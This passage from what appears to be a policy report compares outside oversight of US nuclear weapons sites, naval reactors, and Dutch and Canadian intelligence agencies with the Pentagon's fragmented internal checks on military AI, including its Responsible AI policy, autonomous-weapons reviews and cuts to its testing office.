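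In May 2018 DOE issued an order that sharply limited the Board's access to the contractors at its sites, according to Defense Daily's *Federal Safety Board Details Fears of Lost Access at Nuclear Weapons Sites*. DOE also claimed the right to decide what access the Board needed. GAO, Congress's auditor, later found that claim inappropriate.

Congress responded in the defence act for fiscal year 2020, which lets the Secretary refuse access only to a person who lacks the right security clearance or doesn't need the access for their duties. The act also confirmed that the Board may see drafts and internal advice, as long as it doesn't publish them. Congress then told the two agencies to negotiate an access agreement, which they signed in 2022.

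The Board must tell Congress every six months about any written request that the Secretary refused. For the first half of 2025, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2025) had no refusals to report. A year later, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) listed eight and called its access problems the most significant in its history. Four of them show the range of reasons that DOE's nuclear weapons arm, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), gave:

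| What the Board could not see | Reason given |
|---|---|
| A regular call about safety between NNSA and its sites | The call was only for NNSA staff and contractors |
| Weekly reports from Y-12, a weapons plant in Tennessee | They contained internal deliberations |
| Technical reviews supporting permanent exemptions from safety rules at Pantex | They were for internal purposes |
| The schedule of plutonium experiments in Nevada | It went beyond the Board's mission |

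Some of the refusals followed a memo of 10 March 2026 from two senior officials to DOE's field offices. Under the memo, field staff who suspect that a request falls outside the Board's authority, or are unsure, must withhold the information and refer the request to headquarters. Before the memo, they granted most requests without hesitation.

DOE's legal case is partly sound. The law excludes the safety of atomic weapons from the Board's functions, and some buildings on weapons sites are not defence nuclear facilities. But the sentence after that exclusion gives the Board access to any weapons information it needs for its work, as the Board pointed out in a letter to the Secretary (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2026). The law also leaves the Board to judge what access is necessary.

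The dispute has already stopped one safety review at Pantex. The Board's staff were examining electrical testers that workers use on nuclear explosives, because stray current could be dangerous. They had requested 33 documents and held two meetings with NNSA and its laboratories. On 11 March NNSA paused its cooperation while it considered whether the review was within the Board's jurisdiction. Four months later it had not answered. If an overseer must prove that a danger is within its remit before it can see the evidence, it will tend to miss dangers that nobody has described to it.

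DOE also rewrote many of its own rules and did not show the Board many of the drafts. In August it revised 46 operating directives and cancelled four others under an initiative called Project Velocity. DOE says it is replacing procedural compliance with accountability for performance. A letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) asks the department's inspector general to investigate, partly over concern that the changes end standardised reporting of incidents and injuries. If they do, DOE has weakened its self-monitoring in the same year that it restricted the Board's outside oversight.

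Neugeboren (2026) reports in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* that the access problems continued at the Nevada site into late November. Nobody has publicly linked an accident to them, but that is weak reassurance because the Board's job is to find hazards before they cause accidents.

### Four empty seats

The Board needs three members for a quorum. It lost its quorum in October 2023, regained it in 2024 and lost it again in early 2025, when former chair Joyce Connery retired. The acting chair, Thomas Summers, left when his term ended that October. The only remaining member is Patricia Lee, whose term ends in October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025). The Board has not had all five members since before the COVID-19 pandemic, according to the DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025), so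 presidents of both parties share the blame for the vacancies.

After a year without a quorum, the Board can no longer issue formal recommendations, according to The Spokesman-Review. It can still give advice, and its staff can still carry out reviews. *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025) mentions one of the plutonium facility at Los Alamos. But the Secretary must reply only to formal recommendations, not to advice. Some DOE officials have cited the lack of a quorum as a reason for not answering requests. The Board replies that DOE has a duty to cooperate however many members the Board has.

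Congress unintentionally contributed to this. The act that restored the Board's access also stopped most members from serving past the end of their terms, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025). Members can stay on to preserve a quorum, but this didn't help Summers because the Board already lacked one, as Exchange Monitor explains.

### What Trump v. Slaughter means for such boards

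The White House weakened the Board by leaving seats empty, without firing anyone. It could probably now fire members too. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress cannot require the President to have cause for firing members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent that Congress had relied on when creating many independent agencies. According to *The End of the Independent Agency*, an analysis by the law firm Sidley, the decision covers the heads of all agencies that exercise executive power.

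It is less clear whether that includes the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The Board could argue that it exercises no executive power because it only advises. But it sits within the executive branch, conducts investigations and requires reports from a cabinet secretary. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work, but may not "foist those agencies upon the President", according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*.

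The Court treated the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, differently. In a narrow ruling the same day, it found that the administration had not given a member of the Fed's board a chance to argue her case (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). A nuclear or AI safety board would struggle to claim the same special status.

Congress therefore faces a trade-off if it wants outside oversight of military AI. A body that could halt a system would exercise executive power, so the President could probably dismiss its leaders at will. A body that works for Congress, as GAO does, can have better protection against dismissal, but it can only investigate and report.

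In June 2025 President Trump fired Christopher Hanson from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, after Hanson had spoken about the importance of the commission's independence. No president had fired a commissioner before. At a meeting that summer, a Department of Energy lawyer told colleagues to "assume the NRC is going to do whatever we tell the NRC to do", according to Grist's *DOGE goes nuclear*, a ProPublica investigation.

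Still, the Board needs members more urgently than it needs protection from dismissal. The National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and workers, lost that protection in a federal appeals court in December 2025. But the labor board regained its quorum a month later and began issuing decisions again, according to Mondaq's *The NLRB In April 2026* (2026).

### How the navy regulates itself

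The law that created the Board excludes the navy's reactors from its jurisdiction, and the NRC doesn't license them. Naval Reactors, a joint programme of the Navy and DOE, is responsible for them. It has controlled the design, construction, operation and disposal of reactors for American submarines and aircraft carriers since Admiral Hyman Rickover founded it in the late 1940s.

Naval Reactors has several substitutes for an outside regulator. One is its director's eight-year term, far longer than most senior officers stay in a post. The director answers to both departments, and Hill Heat's *Testimony on the Department of Energy's atomic energy defense activities* (2026) lists the present director, Admiral William Houston, under both his Navy rank and his NNSA post. The departments' secretaries must agree to end the term early, so an admiral who wants a submarine back at sea can't easily get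 rid of a director who objects. Directors don't always serve the full term, however. Admiral John Richardson left in 2015, after less than three years, to become head of the Navy.

The programme's headquarters also employs engineers who understand the reactors well enough to challenge the contractors who build them. Its field representatives work in shipyards and laboratories, report to headquarters rather than to the local manager, and can stop work. Separate teams of experienced nuclear officers regularly examine ships' crews, including how they respond to simulated emergencies.

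By custom, Naval Reactors also asks the civilian NRC and its advisory committee of reactor specialists to review new designs. Their advice isn't binding, and it could become less valuable if the NRC lost any of its independence.

A submarine's captain faces inspectors from outside the ship who have their own expertise and can report directly to someone the captain doesn't command, so calling all this self-regulation is slightly misleading. But Naval Reactors also judges the safety of reactors it has designed. If it makes a wrong assumption, no outside body has the authority to require a correction.

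### How much the navy's record proves

The navy has accumulated more than 7,000 reactor-years, the total years of operation across all its reactors. It reports no reactor accident and no release of radioactivity that has harmed people or the environment. By the rule used for the Nimrod's accident record, such a record rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only accident rates above about one in 2,300 reactor-years. For a fleet of about 100 reactors, that is still compatible with one accident every 23 years.

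The record doesn't show that self-regulation works better than outside regulation either. American nuclear power stations, which have an outside regulator, have had one major accident in roughly 5,000 reactor-years, at Three Mile Island in 1979. At that rate, the navy would have about a one in four chance of going 7,000 reactor-years without an accident. The comparison is rough, because naval reactors are smaller and work under very different conditions.

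The Navy's reactor safety record also depends on what counts as a reactor accident. In 1963 the submarine *Thresher* sank with 129 people on board. The Navy's inquiry concluded that a leak had probably caused electrical trouble and shut down the reactor, leaving the submarine without enough power to reach the surface. Naval Reactors later changed its procedures so that crews could restart a reactor faster. The loss does not count against the reactor safety record because the reactor did not directly harm anyone.

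Self-monitoring has failed in the nuclear navy too. In 2007, the Navy found that sailors on the submarine *Hampton* had skipped checks of the reactor's cooling water for more than a month and falsified the records. In 2014, after a sailor reported being offered exam answers, it uncovered a cheating ring at a reactor training site in South Carolina and expelled at least 34 people. The Navy dealt with both problems before they caused a reactor accident, which counts in favour of its system, but the cheating had lasted at least seven years, a long time for a demanding programme to miss something so widespread.

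Using the US Navy as the example also introduces a selection effect, because people chose it for its success. Other military reactor programmes without a strong outside regulator did much worse. A US Army reactor in Idaho exploded in 1961 and killed its three operators. The Soviet navy had several serious reactor accidents, including an explosion during refuelling in 1985 that killed ten people. The American weapons plants also regulated themselves before 1988. These cases suggest that the US Navy succeeded because of its technical discipline, and that self-regulation without such discipline can be disastrous.

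Secrecy makes the programme's safety record harder to check. Reactor designs are classified, and most public information about the record comes from the programme itself. A large release of radioactivity would be difficult to hide because outsiders can take samples in harbours, but a near miss on a submerged submarine would be much easier to conceal.

### Australia's separate regulator

Australia is trying to combine a nuclear navy with a separate regulator. Under the AUKUS agreement with the US and Britain, it plans to buy American nuclear-powered submarines in the 2030s and later build its own. A 2024 law created the Australian Naval Nuclear Power Safety Regulator, which began work in November 2025. It can license facilities and activities, send in inspectors and enforce safety rules.

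The regulator is separate from the navy and the defence department, but it reports to the defence minister, who can give it directions on national security grounds. Critics, including the Australian Greens, objected that the same minister is responsible for getting the submarines into service. They wanted the regulator to report to a different minister, just as Australia's civilian radiation regulator reports to the health minister. The government replied that the regulator needed close links to defence because its work involved secrecy and specialised knowledge, and that the law protected its independence.

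The critics have a good point about appointment and powers, though moving the regulator to another minister wouldn't give it better information. The first reactors will be American, so the regulator will depend heavily on what the US Navy is willing to share about their design. Australia does not yet have a nuclear submarine of its own, so the regulator has not had to tell the government that one must stay in port.

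### Whether the navy's conditions hold for AI

Since the 1950s, Naval Reactors has worked almost entirely with pressurised-water reactors. A submarine may use the same reactor for more than 30 years, and engineers can apply what they learn on one ship to the rest of the fleet. AI developers replace their models within months. If a military ran one model on 100 machines for six months without a failure, it would have 50 machine-years of evidence, enough to rule out only failure rates above about 6 percent a year. A new model might behave so differently that the military would have to start the count again.

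The navy also has unusually strong reasons to look for its own mistakes. Its sailors live a few metres from the reactor, and a serious accident could lead foreign governments to close their ports to American nuclear ships. The people who run targeting software face no such danger from its mistakes. They also have no equivalent of the instruments that reactor operators use to measure radiation, so no alarm sounds when the software misidentifies a school as a naval base.

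Military AI also differs in who controls the design. Naval Reactors sets the specifications for its reactors and employs people who can check them. Armed forces often buy AI models from companies that developed them for other customers and may not reveal how they trained them. A military office for AI could copy Naval Reactors by appointing a long-serving technical director and inspectors who can stop work without the local commander's permission. Building a staff that understood the models as well as their developers do would take much longer. Until the office had such staff, exempting it from outside oversight would make it more like the weapons plants of the 1980s than the nuclear navy.

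## Intelligence review bodies: outsiders with access to secrets

The strongest objection to external oversight is that an outside body must see a military AI system to judge it, and armed forces can argue that showing secret systems to outsiders is too dangerous. The civilian board for American nuclear weapons sites has staff with security clearances, so secrecy does not always prevent oversight. Intelligence review bodies are a closer comparison, because they examine the files and computer systems of spy agencies, several of which now use AI.

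### The case for keeping outsiders out

Every additional person who knows a secret can leak it, whether by accident, for money or out of conviction. Reviewers would also be attractive targets for foreign spies, because a reviewer may learn the weak points of many projects, while a military engineer normally sees only a few.

A leak about an AI system could be especially useful to an enemy. If a leaked report states that a targeting model fails to recognise vehicles under a certain kind of netting, the enemy can hide its vehicles under that netting. Every copy of the model has the same weakness, and the military may need months to retrain it.

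Oversight can also interfere with command. An officer under attack cannot wait for a committee, and may avoid justified risks if outsiders will later judge the decision with more time and information. The Dutch defence minister, Dilan Yeşilgöz, made a related argument for a new intelligence law in August 2026. She wants safeguards that always allow a check but let her act quickly, according to *Yeşilgöz*, a report by the Dutch news agency ANP. She said the law has to change if the present safeguards mean the country keeps acting too late.

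### The Netherlands: approval first, inspection afterwards

Two bodies oversee the Dutch civilian intelligence service (AIVD) and its military counterpart (MIVD), which is part of the Ministry of Defence. After the minister approves a service's request to tap a phone or hack a computer, the Investigatory Powers Commission (TIB) decides whether doing so would be lawful. Its decision is binding, as AIVD's *Regulatory commission* confirms. The Review Committee (CTIVD) inspects what the services do, mostly afterwards.

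Parliament's lower house proposes the members of both bodies, and the government appoints them for six-year terms, renewable once. At least two of TIB's three members must be experienced judges, and the third has usually been a technical specialist.

CTIVD's inspectors have direct access to all relevant information and systems, so they don't have to ask the services for each document, according to its annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026). They often search the systems themselves, then ask staff to explain what they found. Staff must answer, under oath if necessary. Inspectors can also hire outside experts and enter any premises, though they need the occupant's consent to enter a home. CTIVD took longer to build up technical skill. CTIVD (2017) reported that it had recruited one IT adviser for a technical unit it was still setting up, while CTIVD (2019) describes a staff with legal, operational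 and technical expertise.

Inspectors have found things that were missing from the services' own records at the time. The AIVD once passed on personal data orally to the office of the national counterterrorism coordinator and did not record this until four years later, so anyone checking its files before then would have found nothing wrong.

A larger investigation concerned bulk datasets, which can hold millions of records, mostly about people the services have no reason to investigate. In 2026 CTIVD found that groups of staff had unlawful access to these datasets and that the services had kept large amounts of the data too long, according to Security.NL's *CTIVD*. The logs also contained too little information to judge the services' processes properly, which would have hampered the services' own checks as much as CTIVD's. CTIVD made 13 recommendations. The ministers responsible recognised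 the problems, and the services began improving their logs and building a tool to end access when permission expires.

CTIVD announced the investigation in September 2024 and delivered its report to the interior minister about 21 months later, on 11 June 2026, according to Ministerie van BZK's *Kamerbrief inzake aanbieding rapport nr. 84 van de CTIVD* (2026). A military that replaced an AI model every three months would retire six versions during a review of that length.

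In most cases, CTIVD's inspectors can only recommend changes. In 2024 the ministers fully accepted two of the three recommendations in a report on undercover agents online, according to AIVD and MIVD's *Aanbieding toezichtsrapport 79 over de inzet van virtuele agenten* (2024). CTIVD's separate complaints department can give orders, and in 2022 it ordered the services to destroy five bulk datasets after a complaint from the digital rights group Bits of Freedom. But the 2026 investigation again found that the services had kept some data too long.

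### AI systems that nobody had listed

In 2025, CTIVD examined the services' use of AI. Its *Gebruik van AI neemt toe, beheersing en grip blijven achter* (2026) reports that both services were developing and using AI faster than they were introducing rules and safeguards for it. Neither had central direction or a central overview of its AI systems. CTIVD had warned in 2020 that the services were struggling to turn law and policy into daily practice, and found six years later that they still hadn't done so adequately.

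Rules differed between departments, and some staff did not know which of their systems used AI, according to ANP's *CTIVD*. The services mostly build their AI tools or configure bought ones themselves, so a lot of responsibility falls on the people who manage each system. CTIVD considered these people capable but saw relying on them as a weakness.

Inspectors with the right to open every system still need to know which ones contain AI, so the lack of an overview is a problem for them too. Joop's *Inlichtingendiensten AIVD en MIVD gebruiken ongecontroleerde AI*, an opinion site's summary of a report by the broadcaster NOS, notes that this makes it hard for CTIVD to judge compliance.

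Their remit also covers only part of the armed forces. CTIVD oversees military intelligence, but not army units outside it. In 2020 the newspaper NRC Handelsblad revealed that one such unit, a data-analysis centre, had gathered information about Dutch citizens during the COVID-19 pandemic without a proper legal basis. CTIVD judges whether the services act lawfully, not whether their work is effective. A targeting system could comply with every rule on personal data and still misidentify people, so its overseer would need a mandate to test accuracy.

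The proposed law would merge TIB and CTIVD into one body. In their joint response, described by CTIVD (2026), the two bodies object that the law would widen the services' powers while reducing or postponing outside checks. They also say the new body would get too little money and too few staff, according to ANP's *Kritiek toezichthouders op nieuwe wet inlichtingendiensten*. The government may still change the draft.

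### Canada: a legal right to information

Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) has a wider remit. The 2019 law that created it lets it review anything done by the country's spy service or signals intelligence agency, and national security and intelligence work in any other department. That includes such work in the defence department and the armed forces, though software used only to aim a weapon might not count as intelligence work.

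The cabinet appoints NSIRA's members for up to five years, on the recommendation of the prime minister, who must first consult party leaders in both houses of parliament. The law entitles NSIRA to any information a department holds, including legal advice, except cabinet secrets. Its staff include engineers and computer scientists, but with no more than about 100 employees, it can examine only a small share of what the agencies do.

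A right to information is weaker in practice than direct access to a system. In its early annual reports, NSIRA complained that the signals intelligence agency was slow to answer requests and did not let reviewers search its files directly. If the agency under review searches its own files, reviewers can't easily tell what it has left out.

NSIRA has nevertheless found problems inside the armed forces. In 2021 it reviewed a military counter-intelligence unit that investigates defence staff suspected of being security threats. When the unit searched suspects' work computers, it used a checklist broad enough to capture intimate personal information. NSIRA thought the unit might be wrongly treating internal policy as legal authority for these searches. It recommended that the department suspend the searches until it had established a sound legal basis for them, but could not order this. NSIRA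 must report suspected breaches of the law to the minister, who must pass the report to the attorney general.

NSIRA has also begun a review of how security agencies use and govern AI, which was still in progress in December 2025 (NSIRA, *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, 2025). New Zealand's inspector-general of intelligence has completed a similar review of how both of the country's intelligence agencies use AI or plan to, and published an unclassified summary in June 2026 (Horsley, *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

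### How well the objection holds up

The Dutch experience weakens the argument about leaks, because outsiders there helped to protect secrets by finding gaps in how the services guarded them. In October 2023 police arrested two people on suspicion of possessing and leaking state secrets. They had obtained the secrets through their work for the national counterterrorism coordinator, not through an oversight body. When CTIVD investigated, it found that the AIVD did not routinely check a certificate that people need to see internationally classified information, and that the MIVD was using an unaccredited system owned by the AIVD.

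One case cannot show that reviewers never leak, but reviewers would add few people to those who already know a secret. Suppose 2,000 people have access to a secret AI system and five reviewers join them. If each person is equally likely to leak, the reviewers raise the expected number of leaks by 0.25 percent. If foreign spies make each reviewer ten times as likely to leak, the increase is 2.5 percent. A reviewer's leak might still do more damage, because reviewers see more than one system.

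Publication is easier to control than leaks. The services check CTIVD's drafts for state secrets before it publishes them, and CTIVD can put sensitive findings in a secret annex. It kept one report from 2025 entirely secret and gave it only to a parliamentary committee that meets in private. A report on an AI model could use such an annex to describe the conditions in which the model fails. But the public can't judge a secret finding or press a minister to act on it.

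The argument about command is strongest against approval in advance. In EenVandaag's *Nieuwe spionagewet*, former TIB member Bert Hubert said that 98 percent of requests to hack or intercept already receive approval. That suggests TIB rarely stops an operation, but it doesn't show how long the services wait or which requests they decide not to make. Dutch law already lets a service act first in an emergency and have TIB review the decision afterwards, though the two oversight bodies raised concerns about that procedure in 2025.

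An outside body could approve a military AI system and its conditions of use before deployment, then inspect a sample of its uses later. It would not need to approve individual strikes, so it would not delay decisions in combat, though commanders could still resent the inspections.

### A board without enough members

A government can disable a review body without abolishing it. The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which Congress created after the attacks of 11 September 2001, reviews whether counterterrorism programmes respect privacy and civil liberties. Its reviews cover programmes run by the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department. The president nominates the board's five members and the Senate confirms them for six-year terms.

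On 21 January 2025, a White House official emailed Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, two Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, asking them to resign within two days. The administration fired them when they did not, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). The chair was already due to leave, so only one member, a Republican, remained. The Record reported that the Board could not open or close projects without a quorum, but staff could continue work it had already approved.

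A judge ruled the removals unlawful in May 2025, but an appeal court suspended that ruling on 1 July. It reasoned that Congress must explicitly restrict the president's power to fire such officials, and had not done so in the law creating the Board (Bloomberg Law, *Trump's Firing of Federal Privacy Board Democrats Reinstated*). The court then waited for the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*. In November 2026 the members' lawyer argued before the appeal court that Congress had shown it wanted an independent board by moving the Board out of the Executive Office of the President and deleting a crucial clause from its founding law (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*).

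The removals remain in force while the case continues. *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) notes that the result could affect other agencies. It may matter especially to the nuclear safety board because that board, like the privacy board, investigates and advises but cannot issue orders.

The privacy board's staff have continued to publish reports, including one in spring 2026 on Section 702, a law that lets the government collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants, including their messages with Americans. FBI searches of this material for information on Americans had fallen from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025, and 98.5 percent of searches followed the latest rules. *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, presented the report as a strong argument for renewing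 the law.

The figures may well be right, but a staff report cannot replace a vote by Senate-confirmed members. In 2023, when the Board had all five members, it split three to two over whether a court should approve such searches, and it published both sides. A reader who saw only the new report might also think the Board was working normally.

### What a cleared reviewer would need to see

A reviewer of military AI would need a complete list of systems first, including tools that individual units had built or adapted. For any system on the list, the reviewer would then need to see the following:

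| Material | What the reviewer would do with it |
|---|---|
| Test data | Check whether the labels are right and the conditions realistic, then add new cases that the developers have not seen |
| Logs | Draw a random sample of uses, including those that seemed to go well |
| Incident records | Compare them with the logs to find failures that nobody reported |
| Model versions | Rerun the version in use on a given day and see whether later updates brought back old errors |
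| Operators | Watch them work and ask in private which checks they skip |

Before any review began, the military would have to keep old model versions, along with the settings and data needed to run them. Its logs would have to record what the system recommended, what the operator saw and what the operator decided. The Dutch bulk-data investigation shows that a right of access helps little when the logs are poor.

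To limit the risk of leaks, reviewers could work at a military site on computers that let them read and test but not copy anything out. A security office could log their searches. That office should be separate from the unit under review, or the unit would learn which cases the reviewers had chosen.

Suppose five reviewers examine one targeting aid. They draw 200 of its recommendations from the past month, rerun the version of the model that produced each one, and judge each target using evidence that did not come from the targeting database. They then interview the operators who handled the cases where the reviewers disagree with the system. In a secret report to the minister and a parliamentary committee, they give the error rate and the conditions in which the system fails. In the public report, they say only whether their error rate matched the military's own and whether the military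 has fixed the problems found last time.

The operators would also need a way to contact the reviewers without going through their commander. CTIVD already accepts reports of suspected wrongdoing from current and former staff of the Dutch services. An operator who notices that a system often confuses farm vehicles with rocket launchers could tell the reviewers which cases to examine first.

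## The Pentagon's oversight of its own AI

At least seven groups each check part of the US military's AI, but no American body has the job of inspecting it the way the Dutch review committee inspects intelligence work. The people closest to a system see the most but also have the strongest reasons to want it finished. Groups further away are more independent, though most can only recommend changes. Since 2025 the Trump administration has cut or reorganised several of these checks while pressing the armed forces to adopt AI faster.

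### Who checks, and who can stop a system

The table starts with the programme office, the team that develops or buys a system, and ends with Congress.

| Who checks | Who appoints them | What they can see | Can they stop a system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme office | The service or agency that wants the system | Nearly everything, except what the supplier withholds | Yes, but its job is to deliver the system |
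| Senior review of autonomous weapons | The President appoints the officials who carry it out | What the programme submits | Yes, if the weapon needs a review |
| Responsible AI Division | The Pentagon's AI office | What other parts of the department share | No |
| Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | The President, with the Senate's consent | Test plans and data for the programmes it oversees | It can delay full production of major weapons |
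| Inspector general | The President, with the Senate's consent | Records and staff, unless the Secretary blocks an inquiry to protect national security | No |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | The President, with the Senate's consent, for a 15-year term | Most records, with exceptions for some intelligence | No |
| Congress | Voters | What the Pentagon hands over or a subpoena obtains | Yes, by passing a law or withholding money |

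The test office can delay a major weapon because a law bars full production until the weapon has finished realistic operational tests and the office's director has reported on them. This rule suits tanks better than targeting models, because software has no production line and its developers may change it every few weeks.

Congress has the most power on paper, but after the Minab school strike its members struggled to get even a statement of the cause.

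### The review for autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The department issued it in 2012 and revised it in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but not that a person approve each attack. An officer who understands what a drone will attack, and decides when and where to launch it, could satisfy the rule.

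Some of these weapons need approval twice, before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. Three senior officials must agree each time. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The head of research joins them for the first and the head of acquisition for the second. They consider, among other things, whether the weapon will stay within the time and area that its commander intended, and whether it will stop or ask for instructions if it can't.

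Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the review, including supervised systems that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need. The biggest gap is software that isn't a weapon. A program such as Maven recommends targets and leaves the decision to a person, so it generally falls outside the review, even though a bad recommendation can lead to as many deaths as a faulty drone.

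The reviewers all work outside the programme office but inside the department, under a Secretary who wants AI in the field quickly. The head of research has a further conflict because, since August 2025, that official has also run the Pentagon's AI office and so could be reviewing a weapon that depends on that office's work.

The directive is also department policy, so the department's leaders can rewrite it without a vote in Congress, and they plan to revise it. A law from 2023 requires the Secretary to tell Congress within 30 days of any change, and another from 2024 requires regular reports on the lethal autonomous weapons that the department approves and deploys. The exemptions and the waiver are probably the first parts of a new version to check, because changes there could remove many weapons from the review without altering the words about human judgement.

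### An office with three of its ten staff

The Pentagon's policy for AI in general is called Responsible AI. It began with five ethical principles in 2020. One is that a system should be "governable", meaning that people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off. This is close to a definition of control. A 2021 memo added six tenets, including ones on governance, users' trust, requirements and staff. In 2022 the department turned these into a plan with 64 lines of effort.

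None of this binds a programme as a formal instruction would. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review of the policy, described the tenets as "a memo, right, at the end of the day", according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story carried by KJZZ.

GAO published that review, *Artificial Intelligence*, on 14 October 2026, after a Senate committee requested it. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (the AI office) writes the guidance on Responsible AI, and the armed services and agencies carry it out. The AI office's Responsible AI Division handles most of this work. A 2023 memo authorised ten posts for the division, including an AI ethicist. By February 2026 the office had filled three, and officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during its reorganisation.

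By April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of effort were incomplete. That number doesn't measure how much work remains, because the efforts differ so much in difficulty. One of the first the department finished was having each component, such as a service or agency, name a Responsible AI lead. Naming a lead is much easier than building a tool to test a model, so the remaining 29 may include much of the hard work.

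The department also has a Responsible AI Working Council, where the components are supposed to share methods and settle problems. It did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four components told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems the council could have helped with, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The Air Force, for example, was building its own governance system and had trouble finding out what others were doing.

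GAO warned that the council could lapse again because it had no charter setting out what its members must do or how often they must meet. In its 2022 plan, the Department of Defense had already told the council to formalise its role through a charter, four years before GAO, an outside auditor, recommended the same step.

GAO's auditors began work in September 2024, so they were examining the policy throughout the months when the council did not meet. The public learned of the gap two years later, more than a year after the meetings had resumed. An audit this slow can explain why an internal check stopped working, but its findings come too late to restart the check while a system still needs it.

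The department replied by email that it agreed with both of GAO's recommendations, which were to write a charter and to deal with the division's staffing. GAO told NPR that neither change had happened by 22 October. The Pentagon did not answer when NPR asked for a date.

The department has a mixed record on GAO recommendations it agreed to earlier. It carried out one from 2022 by including principles from GAO's accountability framework in its 2023 AI strategy. But two others, on who is responsible for joint AI work and on identifying the department's AI workforce, were still open in May 2026. By September 2025, GAO had received no new information about the workforce recommendation. GAO cannot order the department to carry out the two open recommendations, so it has now asked Congress to consider doing so.

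### What ten answers can show

GAO also surveyed ten components in the summer of 2025, including the Army, the Navy, Cyber Command and the Defense Intelligence Agency, about one AI project each. The projects ranged from target recognition to AI agents.

Seven respondents said somebody would continuously monitor their system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know. Six offices had identified risks in using the system in operations, and four had not. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that four respondents said none of their project's requirements matched the Responsible AI tenets. However, nine components had set up or begun to set up oversight bodies in their guidance.

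The department had counted 378 AI projects by February 2026. GAO did not pick its ten at random, and it states that nobody should generalise from them. Even if the sample had been random, three "don't know" answers out of ten would only have placed the true share between about 7 and 65 percent at 95 percent confidence, or roughly 25 to 250 of the 378 projects.

Ten answers can be enough to disprove a claim that every project has settled how to monitor its system. They can also show why some projects have not. The Marine Corps reported that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified networks, where much military AI will run. The Air Force reported that it could not learn enough about the data and algorithms behind suppliers' proprietary models. These problems probably affect other projects too, because other services use the same kinds of network and buy from some of the same companies.

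Czyz said that some of the projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain the three "don't know" answers. An official who is still testing a prototype may not know who will monitor it in the field. The seven positive answers are predictions by people working on the projects, and a survey cannot establish whether the monitoring will work. The four offices that had identified no operational risks might have unusually safe systems, or they might not have searched thoroughly for risks.

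A random sample of 60 projects would be much more informative. If 30 percent of those lacked a monitoring plan, the true share across all 378 would probably lie between about 19 and 41 percent. But drawing such a sample requires a complete list, and the AI office believes the real number of projects is higher than 378. The Dutch intelligence services also could not list their own AI systems.

### Fewer testers, and a harder path for complaints

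The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation independently judges for the department whether a weapon works under realistic conditions. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and end its contractor support within seven days, according to *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, a Defense News article on another GAO study from June 2026. He expected the cuts to save $300 million a year. By September the number of posts had risen to 45.

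The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, after staying between 237 and 266 since 2021. The cuts caused part of the fall, but some programmes had also finished testing, and the department had cancelled or merged others. Even with the shorter list, the workload rose from about two programmes per authorised civilian post to nearly four. Staff told GAO that they now covered weapons outside their fields.

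The office lost its directorate for emerging technologies, though it added new units for cyber and space. In February 2026, its oversight list included only 15 of about 110 active projects in the middle tier of acquisition, a streamlined path for fielding systems quickly, which is outside its formal mandate. The office's staff warned that the services could use such paths to avoid legally required tests. GAO found no confirmed case of a faulty weapon reaching troops as a result, but fewer tests also make the department less likely to find one.

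Congress asked the test office to report, within 60 days of a 2026 spending law, on the effects of its own reorganisation. By May the office had not reported.

Anyone in the department can bring a complaint to the Department of Defense Inspector General, which also starts its own reviews. In an evaluation of how the department's AI office governs and buys AI, the inspector general made a two-part recommendation. The inspectors had already verified that one part was complete, and the AI office had agreed to address the other. That is about as much as an inspector general can achieve with cooperative managers, and the office has no power to compel managers to act.

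President Trump fired the Pentagon's inspector general, Robert Storch, in January 2025, along with more than a dozen others across the government. He did not give Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons the law requires. A federal judge ruled in September that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

That same month Hegseth told an audience of generals and admirals that there would be no more anonymous complaints and no more repeat complainants. New rules gave investigators about a week to decide whether a complaint was credible. Hegseth's grievance was reasonable, since a weak complaint can stall an officer's career for months, but early evidence of an AI failure is often weak too. An operator might see a targeting program confuse a tractor with a rocket launcher once, then twice more over the following month. Investigators could dismiss any one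 of those reports after a quick review, and an operator who filed all three could look like a repeat complainant.

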